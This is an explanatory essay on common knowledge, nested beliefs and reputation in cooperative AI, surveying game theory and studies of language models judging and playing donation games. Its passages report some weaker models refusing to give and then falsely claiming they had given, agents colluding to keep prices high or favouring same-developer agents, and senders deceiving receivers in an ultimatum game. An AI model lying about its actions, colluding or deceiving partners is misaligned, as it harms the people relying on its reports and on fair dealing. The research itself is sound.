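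Suppose five is the smallest number of delivered messages that makes it safe to go to the base. Whoever sends the fifth message can't tell whether it arrived. If it didn't, only four messages got through, and four are not enough. The sender therefore can't safely go to the base, so five messages are not enough either. The same argument rules out every other number. Rubinstein concluded that the hikers would both go to the base if the storm were common knowledge, but would both go to the top after any finite number of messages.

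The doubt at each step is significant. Suppose one message in ten gets lost, and a hiker is waiting for a reply that doesn't come. Either her last message was lost, which has probability 0.1, or it arrived and the reply was lost, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability that the other hiker never got her message is therefore 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%.

Mistakes matter less in the donation game than they do for the hikers, because each hiker's best choice depends on what the other is choosing at that moment, and a mismatch is disastrous. Bob is responding to the type of person Alice probably is, and in the earlier example he needed only a rough estimate of her beliefs. A reciprocator who treats a few levels of shared knowledge as common knowledge will often still make the right choice.

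### An experiment on shared and common knowledge

Bolander and colleagues used a game called the Canteen Dilemma to test whether people notice the difference. Two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, at some time between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. Each goes to the canteen or to their office, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go to the office. They do best if they meet in the canteen, almost as well if both go to their offices, and very badly if one goes to the canteen and the other to the office.

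A player who arrives at 8:50 has time for coffee, but her colleague may arrive at 9:00. A player who arrives at 8:40 knows that both have time, but her colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and not know whether she arrived before 9:00. Each ten minutes earlier adds another level of shared knowledge, but no arrival time is early enough for common knowledge. The two players can rule out a mismatch only by always going to their offices.

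The researchers recruited 680 people online, gave each a bonus of $10 and had them play up to ten rounds in pairs. Players lost money in every round, and the amount depended on both the outcome and how certain they said they were. At full certainty, they lost 1 cent for meeting in the canteen, 2 cents for both going to their offices and $9.21 for going to different places. Two players who always chose the office with full certainty would each have kept $9.80. The average player kept $2.36, and only 14% of pairs finished all ten rounds with money left.

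Another 122 students in Denmark played for imaginary money and made similar choices. Overall, about 90% of players went to the canteen at 8:40 and about half did at 8:50. These rates barely changed as the game went on.

The choices alone don't prove that players misunderstood the game. If a player arrives at 8:40, their colleague arrives at either 8:30 or 8:50. At the observed rates, that colleague will go to the canteen about 70% of the time, so a player who switched to the office while others did not would cause more mismatches.

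The players' answers afterwards are stronger evidence. The researchers asked players what time they could have agreed on beforehand as safe for going to the canteen. About three-quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4% correctly said that no such time exists. Also, 89% said that if they arrived at 8:10, it would be common knowledge that both players had arrived before 9:00. Some may have understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense, but the question about a safe time doesn't use the phrase.

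People therefore seem to end the regress much as the Bayesian Reciprocator does, by treating what they share as common knowledge before it is.

### The grain of truth problem

A player can also ignore the levels and try to predict what the others will do, but this is difficult because their behaviour depends on what they predict she will do.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition under which such predictions succeed. A player's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that in games that repeat forever, with every move visible, players learn to predict one another if they are all Bayesian, maximise their expected payoffs and have priors with a grain of truth. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

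*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob consider only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The strategies differ only in that round, which can be any number or infinite. Whatever probabilities Alice gives these strategies, her best reply is to cooperate until Bob seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect first. That strategy is also in the set, so both players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever, which shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee cooperation.

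Adding tit-for-tat to the list breaks this arrangement. After a defection, the best move may now be to cooperate again to restore cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner, and no strategy on the original list does so. Alice's best reply may therefore be missing from Bob's list. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that adding the missing strategy doesn't solve the problem, because it changes Bob's beliefs and so perhaps his own best reply, which may now be missing from Alice's list. The regress has returned in another form, and to stop it the players need a list that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that same list.

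Two later results suggested that no large list of this kind could exist. They are easiest to follow in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. If either player follows a predictable pattern, the opponent can learn it and win every round. The players can avoid this by choosing at random, but a player who maximises her expected payoff has no reason to randomise unless she expects exactly the same payoff from both sides.

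Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise both results. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that, for a class of games including this one, no set of strategies can meet four conditions together:

- Players learn to predict one another.
- The set still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of the moves.
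- For every random strategy, the set has a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the random strategy gives some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that small random changes to the payoffs almost certainly remove exact ties. Rational players then stop randomising and fail to predict one another.

Nachbar's result excludes games in which one move is always at least as good as the others, so it does not directly cover the donation game, where keeping is such a move. But the tit-for-tat example shows that the players' lists can fail in that game too.

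The Bayesian Reciprocator largely avoids the problem. Its prior covers every type in the simulated population, so the prior contains a grain of truth when two players meet in private and see the same moves. This is easy to arrange because the agent considers only the current game, so no player has to find a best reply to another's plan for the whole future.

### Reflective oracles

Suppose Alice and Bob do plan ahead, and each chooses a strategy by running the other's program to see what it will do. Alice's program runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and neither finishes. Leike and colleagues avoid this loop with a reflective oracle. In the theory of computing, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query for answers they might be unable to compute. A query to a reflective oracle has the form "Does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", and T may itself query the same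 oracle.

The answer is yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If it equals p exactly, the oracle may answer at random. (A program that sometimes runs forever leaves some probability unassigned, and the oracle can allocate it to either output.)

Allowing the oracle to answer randomly prevents contradictions. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

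Alice can use the oracle to find her best reply. Let V(give) and V(keep) be the long-run payoffs she expects from her two options, on a scale from 0 to 1. She writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ × [1 + V(give) − V(keep)]

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. She gives if the answer is yes and keeps if it is no. If one option is better, the answer identifies it. If they are equally good, the oracle may choose at random.

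If Alice's beliefs cover all the strategies that programs with access to the oracle can carry out, her best reply is one of those strategies. These strategies also include every strategy that an ordinary computer can carry out, such as tit-for-tat.

The construction avoids Nachbar's result because it doesn't meet his third condition. The list includes random strategies that have no deterministic counterpart of the required kind. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because it needs payoffs that can change by arbitrary real numbers, which no program could represent, and because the oracle can make two options exactly equal in value.

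No computer can work as a reflective oracle. But Leike and colleagues proved that one such oracle is limit-computable, which means that for each query, a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, although it can't determine how close its latest guess is.

Even with a grain of truth, players may do badly if they don't know what game they are playing. In another example from Leike and colleagues, one player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads. Each could win more by changing, but each strongly believes that after any change it would never earn anything again, so neither tries. The researchers' remedy is Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again. Players who do this explore enough to end up close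 to a Nash equilibrium.

Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, say that it did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which Bayesian players know the game. They supply the proof. They construct a strategy, itself on the list of strategies, that gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed, nonzero fraction of the probability that any other strategy on the list would give it. The fraction can differ between strategies. A player who uses this strategy to forecast an opponent has a grain of truth, whichever strategy on the list the opponent uses. They also show that some limit-computable strategies approach best replies in any computable game, even one the players don't know.

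However, all the players must use the same oracle. When several sets of mutual predictions would be consistent, the oracle picks one, which Wyeth and colleagues describe as "a commonly-known fixed point". The players still need a common source of predictions, even though they no longer need common knowledge of past events. Wyeth and colleagues admit that assuming a common source is hard to justify, but suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture.

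### Agents that predict their own acts

In a 2025 paper, Meulemans and colleagues, a team based mainly at Google, include the agent itself in what the agent predicts. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole "universe", including the agent's own future acts and everything it will observe. Other agents in that universe may be trying to predict the agent. The agent revises its probabilities after each of its own acts as well as each observation.

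An agent's own act can be evidence of what another agent will do, because similar agents tend to act alike. Two AI systems may be similar because they come from the same base model or because they arrived at the same solution to similar tasks. If Alice knows that Bob resembles her and learns that she is about to give, she has some evidence about what he will do.

Suppose Alice and Bob choose at the same moment in a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. Let s be the probability that Bob runs the same program as Alice and so makes the same choice. If he doesn't, he gives with probability r. Provided her choice doesn't change her estimate of s, Alice expects these payoffs:

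Give: −1 + 3s + 3r(1 − s)

Keep: 3r(1 − s)

Giving is better by 3s − 1, so she gives if s is above 1/3. The Bayesian Reciprocator has the same threshold for its belief that a partner is of its own type. It gives because it values the partner's payoff, whereas this Alice cares only about her own payoff and gives because her giving is evidence that Bob is giving too. The two agents differ if Alice has already seen Bob's move, because her choice is then no longer evidence about it and she would give only for the sake of later rounds.

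Alice's reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. Alice's choice has no effect on Bob's simultaneous one, so keeping earns her 1 more whatever he does, and on this view even identical copies should defect. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential approach because it makes more cooperation possible and is closer to how current AI models predict. A supporter of causal decision theory could accept their account of prediction and still reject the advice to cooperate.

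If the agent's prior has a grain of truth about the whole universe, itself included, its predictions approach what really happens. The other agents' behaviour depends on what they expect of the agent, what they think it expects of them, and so on. An accurate forecast of their behaviour therefore accounts for every level. Meulemans and colleagues call this infinite-order theory of mind, although the agent doesn't store an infinite series of beliefs. The guarantee applies only in the long run, so the agent may still misinterpret one early refusal.

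In repeated games, these agents approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Cooperation between copies in a single prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium, though not a Nash equilibrium. The beliefs behind it may still be mistaken, because an agent that always cooperates never finds out what its partner would have done if the agent had defected. It may therefore go on overestimating how similar they are.

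Meulemans and colleagues adapt reflective oracles to give the agents a grain of truth. They also offer an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, and prove that it exists. This is an idealised predictor that can forecast universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Their prior covers every computable universe and favours those with short descriptions. Two similar agents take less space to describe than two unrelated ones, so the prior favours universes whose agents are similar.

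### A whole group's beliefs as one point

The geometric proposal mentioned earlier, from Tasha Kim's paper on geometric belief spaces, needs less computation because it leaves out beliefs about other agents' beliefs. The paper appeared in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Each agent has a probability for every possible state of the world, and Kim combines these probabilities into one point in a three-dimensional space. As the agents learn, the point moves mainly in response to agreement between neighbouring agents and consistency with what each agent has observed.

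In tests with 5 to 40 agents, computing time grew roughly as n^0.95, where n is the number of agents, compared with n^1.80 for a two-level recursive method. At 40 agents, an update took 1.19 milliseconds, about a seventeenth of the recursive method's time.

The advantage in performance was less clear. In a search task with 15 agents, Kim's method succeeded 80% of the time and the recursive method 70%, but simply averaging the agents' beliefs also achieved 80% and was faster. When many observations were misleading, on average 95% of agents chose the right option under the geometric method, compared with 76% under simple averaging.

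The method starts from everyone's beliefs, whereas Carol has to infer Alice's belief from what Alice does.

### Recognising a refusal after a private offence

The earlier case in which Bob wrongs Alice in private, and Carol then sees Alice refuse him, shows how the approaches differ.

| Approach | Cost | Main assumption | Can Carol recognise that Alice's refusal was justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
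| Shared belief state | Proportional to N, or up to 2^N groups | What players have both seen is common knowledge | No, because she and Alice did not both see the offence |
| Reflective oracle | Programs can only approach it in the limit | Everyone uses the same oracle | In principle, by learning whom Alice refuses |
| Self-predicting agent | Also idealised | A grain of truth about itself and others, and evidential reasoning | In principle, and it can also learn from its own acts |
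| Geometric belief space | About n^0.95 in tests with up to 40 agents | Everyone's beliefs about the world are available | No, because it doesn't infer beliefs from acts |

If Carol were an ideal predictor, she would assign some probability to Bob having wronged Alice unseen, and would raise that probability if Alice later gave to other people. She would then expect Alice to help reciprocators, even if she never labelled Alice's refusal to help Bob as justified. Carol still might not help Alice, because these predictors, unlike the Bayesian Reciprocator, care only about their own payoffs.

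A less ambitious remedy is to keep the shared record and add an estimate of how likely unseen offences are. Carol wouldn't need to reconstruct what happened between Alice and Bob. In the example, her belief in Alice would stay above 1/3 as long as she put the chance of a private offence above about 19%. The same threshold applied to Bob when he was unsure whether Alice had lost faith in him.

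## What this means for cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research programme on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. It lists four abilities that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and building institutions. Recursive beliefs belong under understanding, and reputation systems belong under institutions, so a designer who chooses between nested models and public records is choosing which of these abilities to rely on.

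Dafoe and colleagues call recursive mind-reading a critical skill in complex social settings, but warn that it can also undermine cooperation. Suppose Alice and Bob care only about their own payoffs and will play exactly three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Alice knows that the third round is the last, so she will defect then. If she also knows that Bob knows this, she expects him to defect in the third round whatever happens, so she has no reason to cooperate in the second. If she knows that he knows that she knows, the same reasoning rules out cooperating in the first round. Players with fewer levels of knowledge than there are rounds can't complete the argument, and some cooperation may survive.

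The Bayesian Reciprocator would not reason its way to defecting like this, because it values its partner's payoff and does not rely on later rounds. The danger comes from combining deep reasoning with selfish aims. Dafoe and colleagues also cite experiments in which people contributed more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly. Some people may cooperate by habit and consider defecting only when they have time to think.

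### How language models judge refusals

If people ask language models for advice about one another, the models' verdicts could act as an assessment rule. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which rule that would be. Each of 21 models received 43,200 short prompts. Each prompt specified whether the model already thought well or badly of the recipient, described a donor who helped or refused, and asked whether the donor was good or bad. The names, wording and kind of help varied.

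When the recipient was good, every model except the small and early Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. When the recipient was bad, most models still approved of helping, but they differed on whether refusing was wrong. In most model families, older and smaller versions came close to image scoring, under which refusing to help a bad person is wrong, and newer and larger ones moved towards simple standing, under which it is acceptable. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, under which refusing to help a bad person is acceptable but helping them is wrong. Some models were far less consistent than others, particularly when the request was vague.

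Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 people who all adopt the same model's verdicts, in a game where recipients gain five times what givers lose. If everyone sees the same reputations, people give about 96% of the time under rules near stern judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. If reputations are private, people almost never cooperate under Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts, but they still cooperate a moderate amount under Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which are close to image scoring.

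People who consult the same model can still disagree, because each of them tells it what they already think of Bob. Under stern judging, their disagreements therefore spread just as they would without a model.

Adding a prompt instruction to consider what they would have done in the donor's place had no consistent effect on the models. Phi-4 moved towards simple standing and so excused more refusals, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro moved towards shunning and Qwen 2.5 7B towards image scoring. This instruction differs from the empathy that helped under private assessment, where Carol judges Alice by Alice's opinion of Bob. The models could not do this because the prompts gave each model only its own opinion of the recipient, not the donor's.

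When told to maximise cooperation, all the models tested moved towards image scoring. In the study's simulation, image scoring produces less cooperation than simple standing when reputations are public, so telling models to maximise cooperation could reduce it.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a three-player game. Each player can contribute 1 to a pool, which grows by some factor before the players divide it equally. The researchers found 128 norms that keep cooperation high and stable even when the pool grows only slightly. All of them require a player to contribute when both co-players have good reputations, and allow a player with a good reputation to withhold when exactly one co-player has a bad one.

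The two models judged each case 50 times, with neutral labels for the two actions. They mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding regardless of the co-players' reputations, much as image scoring does. After reading background on norms that sustain cooperation, they approved more readily of withholding from two bad co-players. When only one was bad, they approved of withholding in a minority of cases.

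Wei and colleagues consider the models too forgiving to keep out free riders, but forgiveness has some merit when players share a pool. If the pool doubles and is split among three players, a contribution of 1 gives each player two-thirds, so withholding it hurts a co-player who cooperates as much as one who free rides. In the donation game, by contrast, Alice can refuse to help Bob without hurting anyone else.

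### Language models that play the donation game

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had language models play the game themselves. They told each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff and never paired the same two agents twice, so giving could benefit an agent only if others heard about it. In one version, only the donor and recipient knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, including praise and criticism.

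In a game with no fixed end, four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, never gave without these messages but gave in 69% to 100% of rounds with them. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with the messages, as the argument about the three rounds predicts, though some ordinary chat models kept giving.

The agents also needed to understand the messages in the same way. When the messages were just a 0 or 1 instead of words, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents knew that 1 meant good. Even then, several models did worse than they had with words.

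The arrangement has a weakness when a refusal is justified. If Alice refuses Bob because of his record, Bob writes the report about her. Other agents can look up what earlier recipients wrote about Bob, but they have to connect those reports to her refusal themselves. In an extension of the experiment, donors could also post their own accounts. Strong reasoning models stayed largely honest and cooperative, while some weaker models refused to give and then claimed they had given. Zhu and colleagues score reputation by subtracting refusals from gifts, so the score does not show whether agents excused justified refusals.

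The agents coped fairly well with dishonest players. They gave less and less to a player who always refused, and most models earned more than a pair of defectors who praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else.

### How well current models follow nested beliefs

A language model needs second-order theory of mind to judge that Alice's beliefs about Bob's character excuse her refusal. Many tests of higher orders are easier than they look. If Alice, Bob and Carol all watch someone move a parcel, the question "Where does Carol think Alice thinks Bob thinks the parcel is?" has three layers, but anyone who knows where the parcel went can answer it.

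*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different events a person needs to consider to settle all the layers of a question. In Hi-ToM, an earlier test with questions up to order 4, only 2.5% of the order-4 questions depended on four different events. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions in which every layer depends on a different event, and asked four models to answer them directly.

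| Order | GPT-6 Sol | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 44.6% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 21.9% |

With extended reasoning on, the four models averaged 60.5% on order-4 questions. In a small pilot, people who couldn't reread the stories answered 6.7% of those questions correctly. Dafoe and colleagues cite a study reporting that people can handle at least seven levels, but shortcuts may have inflated such results.

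When asked what Bob thinks Alice believes, models often report what Alice really believes. The two answers differ when Bob doesn't know what Alice saw, for example after she has misread his gift. This mistake matters particularly for refusals. You et al. found that it accounted for most of the wrong order-2 answers in two smaller models.

The researchers' remedy splits the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model reads the story once and records what happened, who saw it and who knew that they saw it. The program then works out the nested beliefs from these records. Average accuracy at order 4 was 70.3%, compared with 48.3% for the best other method, but at order 2 there was no real difference (67.0% against 67.5%). When the researchers supplied correct records for 90 of the questions, the program answered all of them correctly, so the models' main difficulty on those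 questions was recording who saw what.

### Exclusion, deception and suspicion

Dafoe and colleagues warn that agents can use cooperative skills to exclude others. The Bayesian Reciprocator, a parochial cooperator, does this by design. It helps only agents of its own kind and refuses to help known altruists as well as exploiters.

An AI agent might come to treat agents from the same developer as "its own kind", helping them and neglecting everyone else, including people who behave well by different rules. Sellers' agents that recognised each other could cooperate to keep prices high. The self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues pose a similar risk because they cooperate with agents that resemble them.

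A designer could reduce the problem by making the agent value altruists as well, but altruists also give to selfish players, so supporting them helps exploiters indirectly.

Deception is a risk when one agent reasons more deeply than another. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies deception in 12 rounds of the ultimatum game that Levine used, in which a sender makes offers and a receiver accepts or rejects them.

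The receiver, which has order-1 theory of mind, assumes that the sender either haggles or makes offers at random. A haggler opens with almost nothing and offers more after a rejection, so the receiver should reject its low offers at first. Rejecting a random sender's offers doesn't change later ones, so the receiver should accept anything worthwhile. A sender with order-2 theory of mind exploits this reasoning by opening with an offer too generous for a haggler, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers, and the receiver keeps accepting them.

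A receiver that can't understand the trick may still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues have it check whether the offers, and its own earnings, are typical of any sender it knows about. If they aren't, it rejects every offer from then on. This threat makes deception less profitable. In one setting, it reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. But if the check is too strict, the receiver also starts rejecting every offer from senders that really are random, and loses money.

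A selfish agent could deceive observers of refusals in much the same way. If it knew how they judged refusals, it could save its own for partners with bad reputations, or for the turn after a partner's slip, when observers would excuse them.

Agents can also be too suspicious. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates the same game with a receiver of order 3, which understands the sender's trick. This receiver does better against the deceiver but worse against simpler senders. It needs about five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, while the order-1 receiver needs two. It also mistakes an ordinary haggler for a random sender, because the haggler's low opening offers don't look like the deceiver's, and it does not correct the mistake. It accepts most of the haggler's offers, so it doesn't discover that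 rejecting them would bring better ones.

Alon and colleagues give the example of a friend who doesn't wave back. Perhaps the friend didn't see you. A deeper reading is that the friend saw you and chose to ignore you, and a still deeper one is that the friend followed you there to upset you. An agent that estimates its partner's theory-of-mind order, as Mu and colleagues' agents do, is less likely to assume the deepest reading every time.

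### A failed delivery

A hypothetical case helps to compare a designer's options. Three manufacturers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, use AI purchasing agents that supply one another with spare parts when one company runs short. Each favour costs the supplier 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient. Birch's agent promises Alder a shipment, but according to Alder's records, nothing arrived. A week later Birch runs short, and Alder's agent refuses to help. Cedar's agent hears about the refusal before Alder asks Cedar for parts.

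The other agents could misread Alder's refusal in several ways:

- **Accident:** Birch sent the parts, but the lorry broke down. Birch's agent takes Alder's refusal for greed.
- **Missed scan:** The parts arrived, but nobody at Alder scanned them. Birch's agent believes that it kept its promise, so the refusal looks unprovoked.
- **Missing history:** Cedar's agent never heard about the failed delivery and blames Alder.
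- **False excuse:** Alder's agent would have refused anyway, and the others wrongly excuse it.

The table shows which of these mistakes each design prevents.

| Design | Accident | Missed scan | Missing history | False excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public record with a suitable rule | Prevents | Ends the feud but blames Birch | Prevents | Leaves |
| Training with varied partners | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
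| Explicit nested models | Prevents | Prevents if Birch suspects a missed scan | Prevents if Cedar allows for unseen events | Leaves some doubt |
| Shared log | Prevents if it includes the breakdown | Prevents if it includes the arrival | Prevents if Cedar can read it | Exposes some |

With a public record, all three agents can see that Birch failed to deliver. Under simple standing, Birch can make amends with its next delivery, and nobody has to know about the lorry. But if the parts did arrive, the record spreads Alder's mistake to everyone, and Birch has to make amends for a failure that never happened. The record also excuses Alder's refusal even if its agent would have refused anyone. If a language model assigns the labels, the designer has to specify the rule, because many of the models tested so far would give Alder a bad label for a justified refusal.

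Agents trained with varied partners would have to work out for themselves how to respond. Weis and colleagues got agents to cooperate this way, but their games had only two players and no mistakes. Training for this case would need to include lost shipments, missed scans and third parties who know only part of the story. Even if the agents then did well, Cedar's engineers would struggle to tell whether their agent had excused Alder or had learned that supplying Alder is to its advantage.

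If Birch's agent has an explicit nested model, it can reason about Alder as Bob did about Alice. With the same probabilities, it should send the next shipment if it thinks there is more than about a 19% chance that Alder has lost faith in it, whether because of the breakdown or a missed scan.

This threshold affects how Birch's agent should use an unreliable language model. Suppose the agent asks one whether Alder has lost faith, when both answers are equally likely beforehand and either answer is right 62% of the time. GPT-6 Sol scored 62% at order 2, although that test used harder questions than yes or no. If the model answers no, there is still a 38% chance that Alder has lost faith, so Birch should send the parts whatever the answer. An agent that treated the "no" as certain would refuse to send them and could start a feud. The answer should change Birch's decision only if the model is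 right more than about 81% of the time.

A shared log lists events and who has read about them but, unlike a public record, contains no verdicts. The carrier could enter the breakdown or the arrival of the parts, and both agents would have to open the log before answering any request. Each would then know that the other had seen the entry. If the connection sometimes fails, the log can't create strict common knowledge, for the same reason that the hikers' messages couldn't. But Dafoe and colleagues suggest that two or three levels of shared knowledge may be enough for people in practice, and Alice and Bob needed only rough estimates of each other's beliefs. The log would also record who saw what, which language models have trouble doing for themselves.

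The log could also expose some false excuses. If Alder's agent refused to help Birch before it learned of the failed delivery, the delivery can't have been its reason. If it already knew, the log doesn't show whether it would have helped otherwise.

Alder and Birch may not want Cedar to see their delivery data. A log that only they can read would show them what happened to the parts, but Cedar's agent would still see an unexplained refusal and have to estimate the probability that Alder had a reason. It would therefore need a model of Alder's beliefs, even though the other two agents could manage without one.
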